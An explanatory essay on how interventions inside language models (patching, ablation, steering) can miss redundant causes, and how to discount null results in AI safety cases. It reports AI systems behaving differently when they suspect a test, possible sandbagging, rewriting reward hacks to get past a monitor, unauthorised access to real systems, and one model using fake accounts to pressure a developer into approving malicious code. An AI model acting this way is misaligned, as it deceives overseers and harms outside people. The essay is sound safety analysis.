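# Blind spots of intervention-based interpretability and how to discount its evidence in AI safety cases

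## What internal interventions measure and what a safety case has to show

Intervention-based interpretability is a family of methods for studying how a neural network produces its behaviour. A researcher changes some of the numbers the network computes between input and output, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. A large change means that the altered part had something to do with the behaviour. If the output barely changes, the natural interpretation is that the part did not matter.

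Much of this work concerns large language models. Developers now cite such experiments when they argue that a model is safe to release, so part of a safety argument can depend on a finding of "no effect." It is therefore important to know when the natural reading of such a finding is wrong.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Researchers call these scores logits, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Between input and output, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mostly move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that transforms the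 information at a single position. Heads and MLPs all take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer n is a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here h₀ stands for the initial numbers for the input tokens, and each bracket holds what one layer's attention heads and MLP added.

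A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes. A component is any part that a researcher can change separately, such as an attention head, a neuron or a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many numbers at once). Interventions are practical because each layer's contributions are added to a shared stream, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. But every later component takes its input from the altered stream and may respond to the change.

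### A patching experiment on "The manager"

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates activation patching, the most common intervention, with subject-verb agreement. A model should score "is" above "are" after "The manager", and "are" above "is" after "The managers". The two prompts are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in grammatical number.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes roughly the following procedure. A researcher runs the model on "The managers" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The manager" and records the logits for "is" and "are". The researcher then runs "The manager" again, but replaces one attention head's output with the output saved from that head on "The managers". Everything downstream runs as usual. The researcher records the two logits again, then repeats the procedure for the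 next component.

With invented scores, the results for two heads might look like this:

| Run | Logit for "is" | Logit for "are" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager", untouched | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| "The managers", untouched | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| "The manager", head A patched | 12.6 | 12.0 | +0.6 |
| "The manager", head B patched | 13.9 | 11.0 | +2.9 |

The effect of a patch is the difference in the untouched run minus the difference in the patched run. For head A, that is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4. The distance between the two prompts is 6.0, so swapping this one head's output moved the model 40% of the way from singular to plural. For head B, the effect is 0.1, under 2% of the distance. Most people would conclude that head A carries grammatical number and head B doesn't.

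Heimersheim and Nanda give a good reason to score by logit difference rather than probability. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream, so each component's addition changes the score by a roughly fixed amount. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

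The choice of prompts matters even more. Suppose a researcher wants to learn how a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" can identify the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian can identify those that handle the language. In the manager example, any component that registers "a verb comes next" does the same thing on both prompts, so patching doesn't change it and the experiment can't reveal it.

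Copying altered activations into a normal run, as here, is called noising. The reverse, denoising, copies normal activations into an altered run and can pick out different components.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) intervened on neurons in several pre-trained models and found two distinct mechanisms for agreement. The sentence's syntax determined which one the models used. A patching result from "The manager" may therefore not hold when the same phrase appears in a longer sentence. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, likewise treats a patching result only as evidence of causal contribution under one particular setup.

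### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a specific alternative. The researcher sets the activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on some other input. In the example, zeroing head A would remove whatever that head carries about number, along with everything else it carries. If "is" then became less likely, the researcher would know that the head mattered but not which piece of its information was responsible. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Zeroing is also problematic because zero has no special meaning for most components. Ablation is still useful in practice because it needs no matched pair of prompts, and for many behaviours that matter to safety, nobody has a clean pair.

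Steering adds or suppresses a direction in activation space while the model runs. A common method computes a vector v by taking the average activation over prompts of one kind and subtracting the average over prompts of another kind. The researcher then replaces the stream h at some layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If v is built from plural minus singular prompts, a positive α should push the model towards "are". Unlike a patched activation, which the model produced on some prompt, a steered activation is constructed, and with a large enough α it may resemble nothing the model computes by itself.

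In the best-known example, researchers have found directions that make a model more likely to refuse requests when added and less likely when suppressed. Barez and colleagues treat such a result as evidence that the direction influences refusal, but not as an explanation of how refusal works. The added vector may disturb several features at once, and other structures that affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

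### Why an intervention is evidence of a cause

All three procedures rest on an old idea about causation. David Hume wrote in 1748 that, for a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis quoted this line at the start of *Causation* (1973) and developed it into a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* quotes his guiding idea that we think of a cause as "something that makes a difference". As Mueller states the test, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The second condition is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise.

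Counterfactuals are hard to observe outside a computer. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same morning. But a researcher with full access to a network can run it twice on the same prompt and change one head between runs, so head A's score of +0.6 directly measures what would have happened. The score is a matter of degree, while the original test was all or nothing, but Lewis's later work allows for causes that influence how an event occurs, not just whether it does.

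Correlation is much weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, and it predicts "is" or "are" from head B's activations with 99% accuracy. Head B may still play no part in choosing the verb. An earlier layer might detect the plural noun and pass that information along two routes, one to head B and another that determines the verb. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a correlation is as consistent with a hidden common cause as with direct causation, and that researchers can tell the two apart by intervening. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns of the same confusion in research on models that reason in their activations instead of in written text, arguing that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that an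 observer can decode.

Interventions also justify only limited claims. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a successful probe justifies the claim "refusal is decodable from this layer", and a successful intervention justifies the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. The intervention doesn't justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the result to hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

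On Lewis's account, counterfactual dependence is enough for causation but isn't required for it. Something can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it, for instance because another cause could have produced the same effect. So a positive result from an intervention is fairly good evidence that a component is a cause, but a null result is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

### What a safety case contains

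In a safety case, a developer argues step by step and with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted them. Interest in safety cases for the most advanced AI systems has grown since 2024.

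Suppose a company wants to let a model keep its accounts. The top claim of its safety case is that the model is safe enough for that job. One supporting claim is that the model won't falsify records to hide its own mistakes. As evidence, the company reports that the model falsified records in four of 1,000 simulated tasks. A sceptic objects that the model may have behaved well because it recognised the simulations as tests. So the company adds a claim that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising a test.

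As evidence, its researchers find a direction in activation space that is active when text looks like a test, suppress it, and run the 1,000 tasks again. The model falsifies records in four tasks, as before. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that if good conduct depended on recognising tests, suppressing that recognition would have led to more misconduct, but it did not.

The further claim is an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism or disposition. The company was hoping to find no effect. The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the suppression would have worked on a model that behaved well only in tests.

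A missing argument can hide this sort of premise. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They also object more broadly that safety cases for AI tend to be justifications written after development, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the first design decisions through to the system's retirement. An aircraft, for example, is safe to fly because of choices made throughout its design, not simply because its test flights succeeded. This objection is especially serious for claims that something is absent, because the evidence is often only that a search found nothing, and its value depends on how well the method can detect what it is looking for.

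### Misses and false alarms

A smoke detector has two error rates that are easy to confuse, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose an inspector lights 100 small test fires and the alarm sounds for 90 of them. The detector's sensitivity, the probability that it responds when there is a fire, is 90%, and its miss rate is 10%. If the alarm also sounds on 50 of 1,000 days without a fire, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

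A detector's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity need to be measured separately. A smoke detector with a dead battery has a false-alarm rate of zero, but its sensitivity is also zero, so its silence is no evidence that there is no fire. Measuring its sensitivity requires testing it with a fire.

An intervention gives a false alarm when it clearly changes the output even though the supposed mechanism isn't there, perhaps because the intervention itself disrupted the model. It misses when the mechanism is there but the result is null. The miss rate matters most to a reviewer assessing a claim that a mechanism is absent, and a paper with many striking positive findings may contain no information about it. Mueller suspects that ablation-based methods have significantly lower sensitivity (which the paper calls recall) than researchers expect. This suspicion is based on how much redundancy other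 studies have found in trained networks, not on a count of hits and misses, so it doesn't establish how much lower the sensitivity is.

### Why more data may not help

Some errors are random. Head B's measured effect varies a little from prompt to prompt, and these fluctuations average out over many prompts. If single measurements have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ones has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so using a hundred times as many prompts reduces the average's standard deviation to a tenth.

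Other errors have a fixed direction. Write b for the amount by which a method is off on average. The expected squared error of the final estimate is then

b² + σ²/n

More data shrinks the second term towards zero and does nothing to the first.

Suppose head B, with its measured effect of 0.1, actually makes a contribution of its own of 1.0 to the choice of verb. Whenever a researcher patches it, some other component makes up 0.9 of the loss. The estimate will then average about 0.1, so b is −0.9. If σ is 1.0, an estimate of 0.1 from four prompts has a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.1, which contains the true value but is too wide to be much use. With 10,000 prompts, the interval narrows to 0.08 to 0.12 and no longer contains the true value.

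Mueller argues that the errors of counterfactual methods are directional in this sense, biasing findings in "specific and predictable ways". A larger sample won't remove such a bias, but a reviewer who knows its direction can at least allow for it.

The company's accounts experiment has the same weakness. The model falsified four records before the suppression and four after, which may mean that its good conduct has nothing to do with recognising tests. But the number would also stay the same if the model registered tests in some other way as well, or if the researchers derived their direction from texts so unlike the accounting tasks that suppressing it did nothing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector which stops working raises no error. They also describe a hypothetical team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation, when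 the circuit could lie in the other 70%. In each case, a null result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the method could not have found it.

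## Finding where a safety argument relies on internal interventions

A developer's risk report can be well over a hundred pages long, and an experiment on the model's activations may take up a single paragraph. Reviewers have to find a null result and work out which conclusions depend on it before they can decide how much it should count.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is a good report to practise on. It concerns Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company's staff used heavily and a small group of outside customers could try. In 60 pages, Anthropic considers whether the model might act on its own in ways that make serious harm more likely later, for instance by quietly sabotaging safety research. One experiment on the model's internals contributes to the answer. It takes up a paragraph on page 28, part of another on page 29 and half a sentence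 on page 43.

### Working down from the conclusion

The easiest way to find where a safety argument relies on internal interventions is to start with its conclusion and trace what supports it. Anthropic, for example, judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" after separately estimating how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Evidence about the model's dispositions goes into the first estimate.

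A lot depends on that estimate. The company worked through six routes to serious harm, such as hiding a backdoor in code or copying the model's weights to an outside server, and graded every mitigating factor as weak or moderate. "Likely lack of propensity", meaning that the model probably wouldn't try, earned a moderate grade on five of the six routes, and nothing else earned a higher one. Heavily compressed, the argument behind that grade goes like this:

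1. The risk of serious harm is very low.
2. One reason is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything of the kind.
3. One reason to believe this is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, a mix of simulated scenarios, automated audits and records of real use, found no sign of dangerous hidden goals.
4. The simulated scenarios are informative because the model's good behaviour in them did not depend on recognising them as tests.
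5. One reason to believe that is an experiment in which suppressing the model's recognition of tests had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Only step 5 reports an intervention. But if the experiment could not have detected a problem, step 4 loses one of its supports, which makes steps 3 and 2 less certain too. How much less certain depends on the other evidence at each step.

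A reviewer should mark every place where a change to internal activations supports a claim. Words such as "inhibit", "suppress", "ablate", "steer" and "patch" usually signal one, but some similar-looking experiments change the model's text or weights instead. For example, Anthropic's researchers changed the text by replacing a model's written reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved mathematics problems just as well, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. They also tested a version of the model with different weights, which they had trained to refuse less often, to check whether refusals were lowering the model's scores on covert tasks. Both experiments can mislead, but for different reasons than a change to activations can.

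Other methods read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models trained together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model classified a situation as a test without writing so. Like a probe's output, however, a description doesn't establish that the information in the activation affected the model's behavior.

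Some passages are too vague to classify. Anthropic wrote that it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of white-box investigation of recent models, and referred readers to the system cards, the technical documents it publishes with each model. "White-box" only means that the investigators could see inside the model, so they may have read activations, changed them, or both. A reviewer has to check the system cards before deciding how to discount the result.

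It also helps to compare the summary with the body, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can get the wrong risk rating. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, the executive summary listed the alignment risk as "low", while Section 2.4 listed it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25.

### Four kinds of claim

The same experiment can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, so the next step is to sort the marked passages by the claim each intervention is meant to support. Four kinds of claim cover the cases that matter here.

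| Kind of claim | Example | Result offered as evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | This direction influences refusal | Suppressing it changes how often the model refuses | The change disrupted the model in some general way |
| Absence | The model has no hidden goal of sabotage | Interventions meant to expose such a goal change nothing | The goal exists, but the interventions didn't reach it |
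| Completeness | These 20 attention heads account for refusal | The model still refuses when researchers ablate everything else | Other heads produce refusals on prompts that nobody tried |
| Test validity | The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Suppressing test recognition leaves the test results unchanged | The model still recognised the tests |

The main worry is a false alarm for a presence claim and a miss for an absence claim. A completeness claim is harder to support than either, because it covers every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Joshi and colleagues' warning about calling a layer *the* refusal mechanism applies to completeness claims.

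Test-validity claims should have their own category because other evidence depends on them. The accounting company, for example, used an intervention to argue that its four falsified records in 1,000 tasks were a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. If that argument fails, the count is still correct, but it may be weak evidence of how the model will behave at work.

A claim of one kind can also depend on an unstated claim of another. Suppose a developer suppresses a model's representations of testing, sees no change in behaviour, and concludes that the model's good behaviour does not depend on recognising tests. The developer is making an unstated completeness claim, that no other representations mattered, but the model may well represent tests in more than one way.

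### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic calls its technique realism steering. The company says researchers inhibited internal vector representations related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, and measured the effect on a range of behavioural evaluations.

A typical experiment of this kind steers with a direction v built from texts that look like tests and texts that look like ordinary use. One option is to subtract a fixed amount of v from the residual stream h:

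h′ = h − αv

Another is to remove whatever the stream contains along that direction, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The first version pushes every activation the same distance away from "test", including activations that have little to do with testing. The second does nothing when the stream has no component along v. With either version, the researchers compare the rate of bad behaviour with the rate in a run without the intervention.

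In Mythos Preview, suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) and with misuse. It had "limited" effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic had seen much the same pattern in earlier models.

The increases suggest that ordinary tests somewhat understated how willing the model was to help with misuse. They also make it unlikely that the suppression had no effect. But steering may simply have disturbed the model and made it less careful, in which case the increases are weak evidence about test recognition.

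What they can't establish is how thoroughly the suppression worked in the scenarios about deception or power-seeking. Some simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Let p be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, k the share of those in which suppression removes the recognition, and Δ the difference between how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test and how often it misbehaves when it does. If the intervention has no side effects, the rise that researchers should see is

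p × k × Δ

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Suppose suppression removed this suspicion half the time, and the model misbehaved 20 percentage points more often when it suspected nothing. Measured misbehavior would then rise by 0.29 × 0.5 × 20, or 2.9 points. Many people would call that rise limited, but a 20-point difference between tests and real use would be alarming.

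The values for k and Δ are invented, and p surely varies between scenarios. According to the same summary, the scenarios in which the model wrote about being tested were mainly the most extreme ones and those designed to resemble tests. If unstated recognition follows the same pattern, p is higher in extreme scenarios, and a large Δ would be easier to see there. But a reviewer would need separate values of p and k for each behaviour, and can't get them from the word "limited".

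### What Anthropic concluded, and what it relied on more

Anthropic listed three safeguards against the possibility that evaluation awareness had distorted its assessment: realism steering, records of real use by its staff during an internal pilot, and more realistic audits. In these audits, the model worked with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's own code. Anthropic largely set the audits aside because it hadn't measured how much they helped. It concluded that pilot use and steering together made the risk from evaluation awareness low.

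Anthropic called real use its "primary mitigation", arguing that evaluation awareness can't distort data that doesn't come from evaluations. Steering covered the extreme or adversarial situations that rarely come up in an office. In those situations, it was meant to provide evidence against "realism-gated" misalignment, bad behaviour that appears only when the model takes a situation to be real.

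For that job, the company admitted it had no "direct evidence that realism steering would reliably detect such misalignment". It cited a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues as some general support for the technique, but added that nobody had shown the findings carried over to its setting. It also acknowledged that its researchers hadn't used steering in the most realistic audits. Because of these gaps, the experiment's sensitivity was unknown. The result could still be evidence, but nobody could say how strong.

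Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic did measure sensitivity. It tested part of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a trick instead of doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of the examples often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview was given many attempts to rewrite examples the monitor had caught, and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the alarm threshold. Steering has no comparable number. A reviewer can fairly ask why, although planting a known case of realism-gated misalignment is harder than collecting reward hacks. The wider audit had also recently missed a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

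Anthropic stated the result with fewer caveats in the overall assessment, 15 pages after the original account. It wrote that realism steering "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". This changes "limited" effects on deception to no increase, and no longer mentions that evidence of sensitivity was missing. The modest increases reported earlier may still be consistent with this statement, because the report's threat model excludes intentional misuse, so more cooperation with harmful instructions might not count as "risk-relevant". Joshi and colleagues' standard would allow the narrower claim that suppressing these representations had limited effects on these behaviours in these audits.

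Anthropic relied more on evidence from real use than on steering. Real use has one clear advantage, because it had already exposed problems. The most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, not in the evaluation suite. Monitoring of internal use also found dishonesty about such behaviour, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two completions per million. The main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that everyday office work is less varied and less adversarial than a purpose-built test.

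Searches of records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from later in the year. The company scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts for cases where Claude might have reached the open internet, and found three in which it had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had overlooked another set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. A much broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. These incidents happened in evaluations, not pilot use, and Anthropic's main monitoring didn't cover most evaluations. Still, a reviewer should ask for the miss rate of a transcript search, as they would for steering.

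Anthropic's other argument was that Mythos Preview couldn't have hidden a dangerous disposition even if it had one. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate on transcripts with long written reasoning was about 3.8%, which was low but up from roughly zero in earlier models. Anthropic conceded that the model could probably recognise this as a test and might have underperformed on purpose, so part of the evidence that it couldn't fool tests depends on it having tried to succeed in this one. Anthropic thought deliberate underperformance unlikely, partly because scores had risen plausibly from one model to the next.

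### What happened to the argument after April

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, about Claude Opus 4.6, already covered test recognition, alongside exploratory interpretability work, under the claim that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment. The report rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Between that report and the next, Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.8, which reported better results on most measures of alignment but also "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

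Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. Its more formal structure of numbered claims makes the dependence on testing easier to trace. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One of its four supports, Claim 3.4, is the alignment assessment. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, traces the argument further to Claim 3.4.2, which is that evaluation awareness only partially undermines the assessment.

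So Anthropic still claimed that its tests were informative despite evaluation awareness, but less strongly. In April it called the risk that test recognition had undermined its conclusions "low". By August it said that test recognition did partly undermine the assessment, and it listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". A reviewer should check that the researchers repeated the steering experiment on the newer models before applying April's result to Claim 3.4.2.

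thezvi doubts even the weaker version, and for a good reason. A model with a dangerous disposition has more cause than a harmless one to behave differently in tests, so evaluation awareness does the most damage in exactly the cases where the assessment matters most. In the arithmetic above, Δ isn't a fixed property of language models in general. It may be close to zero in most models and large in the one that a reviewer should worry about, which is why similar results across earlier models are only limited reassurance about a new one.

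Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the four cases that Anthropic later assessed, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that mistakes a real company's server for part of an exercise may do harm *because* it thinks it is in a test, whereas recognising a test is usually expected to make a model behave better. If it does harm for that reason, Δ would be negative, and suppressing test recognition would make the model look safer.

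The system card for Mythos 5.2, from the autumn, contains a different sort of evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator equipped with interpretability tools goes through each audit transcript, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect test recognition to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't directly comparable, because it counted transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.)

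cheema objects that the card contains little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The objection seems right as far as the scores go. When a judge model connects an internal reading to a choice, it is interpreting an observation. An intervention would test whether the choice changes once the recognition is gone. The scores suggest that p has grown, which makes the effect more important to measure, but they don't supply Δ. A developer who wanted to argue from this card that test recognition hadn't distorted the audit would need more than the 43%.

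### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the February version and the revised March version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and published both reviews in March 2026. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted text and other materials. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis could improve it in places. Clear reporting does not show that a search is sensitive, because a developer can describe a search perfectly without knowing how often it misses what it is looking for.

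The October review was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

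Terms like these limit what an outside review can establish about sensitivity. A reviewer who has only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but needs access to the model, or at least to the underlying data, to measure how often an experiment misses. It helps to check what the reviewers had access to before citing their review in support of a safety argument.

Other developers face the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer can work down from the conclusion of any of these companies' safety arguments in the same way.

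### A live dispute about test recognition

Claims about a test's validity can quickly become practical disputes. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

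Anthropic and the institute both investigated further and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the difference.

Suppressing test recognition in the newer models could help to settle this. If the aggressive behaviour returned, and checks ruled out general disruption, that would be good evidence that the models had behaved less aggressively because they recognised the tests. If nothing changed, the training explanation would gain some support, but how much would depend on how well the researchers could show that they had removed every way the models could recognise a test.

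## Why removing one component misses redundant causes

A model that has two ways of recognising tests may behave exactly the same after a researcher suppresses (ablates) one of them. Philosophers debated this kind of problem long before anyone experimented on language models, and Mueller thinks it makes ablation predictably miss causes.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Neither throw caused the break according to the counterfactual test, which can't be right. This is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each enough on its own.

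Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Only Suzy broke the bottle, but it would still have broken without her. This is preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. A hospital's emergency generator, which starts only when the mains supply fails, is this kind of backup.

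The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the problem of overdetermination for experiments on networks. Its example is a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same time.

Mueller argues that redundancy is much more common in neural networks than in situations like the bottle example, which can seem contrived because rocks rarely hit simultaneously. One layer contains thousands of neurons acting at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also delete many of a trained network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance.

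Redundant components can have different functions. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third neuron that predicts the names of countries. On questions about capital cities, either detector might be enough, so a researcher who removed one neuron at a time and used only those questions could miss both. A question about rivers might activate only the geography neuron, so removing it would have a visible effect. This is one reason Mueller recommends testing on varied inputs.

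### Two heads and a ceiling

A small invented case shows how the miss happens. Two attention heads, A and B, each send 3 units to a later component, which passes on whatever it receives up to a limit of 3:

output = min(3, a + b)

| Heads removed | Units received | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who removed the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If they added the two results, they would predict that removing both heads has no effect, but removing both eliminates the entire output. Testing more prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

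The ceiling causes this. If each head sent 1.5 units, the later component would pass on all 3, and removing either head would lower the output by 1.5. When each head sends 2 units, the later component receives 4 but passes on only 3, so removing either head lowers the output by 1. The two single effects then add up to 2, while the joint effect is 3. The same thing can happen in real networks without a hard limit. Mueller's own example is an S-shaped response that is nearly flat at the top, so a second active neuron adds very little.

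Preemption can produce the same outputs as overdetermination. Suppose head B sends 3 units only when head A sends nothing. Removing A leaves the output unchanged because B replaces it, removing B also changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 3 units. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to measure B's contribution in the intact model, which is 3 units under overdetermination and zero under preemption.

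Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the original cause in a case of preemption and miss only the backup. That seems too optimistic, because it holds only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, ablating the original cause leaves the final output unchanged, so a researcher who measures only that output would miss both causes.

In a case of preemption, researchers who know about head A can remove it and see which other components start to matter. With overdetermination, they may have to test sets of components without knowing where to begin, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with set size. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than nine quadrillion sets of eleven.

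### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary". Across 100,000 similar examples, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name. The paper traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, where a circuit is a set of components that work together on a task. Three of these heads, called name movers, had the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. They attend to that name and copy it to the output.

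The circuit contained several heads of each type, so the team removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

With the name movers removed, other heads pushed the model towards "Mary". The researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four closely resembled the original three. The other four were more varied, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Anyone who judged the name movers' importance by the 5% drop would have dismissed the three heads that contributed most to the answer.

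Wang and colleagues also noted that if a model has two identical circuits and either can produce the answer, an explanation that includes only one still reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Checking whether the circuit can do the task therefore won't expose the omission. So they removed the same heads from their circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit looked complete when they removed heads at random or one whole type at a time. But when they chose heads one by one to make the disagreement as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original difference. A developer who reports that an explanation passed a completeness check should explain how the researchers chose what to remove.

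The team suspected that dropout caused the backups. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network does not come to depend too heavily on any one of them.

### From the Hydra effect to self-repair

A year later, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups to form, though it may still contribute to those in GPT-2. They tested a model of about 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays.

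The researchers removed one layer at a time and compared two measures of its importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when they remove the layer and let everything after it respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer can also disrupt later components that use its output, but it was smaller in most layers and on most prompts.

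This was partly because a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less once the missing attention layer had stopped promoting it. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

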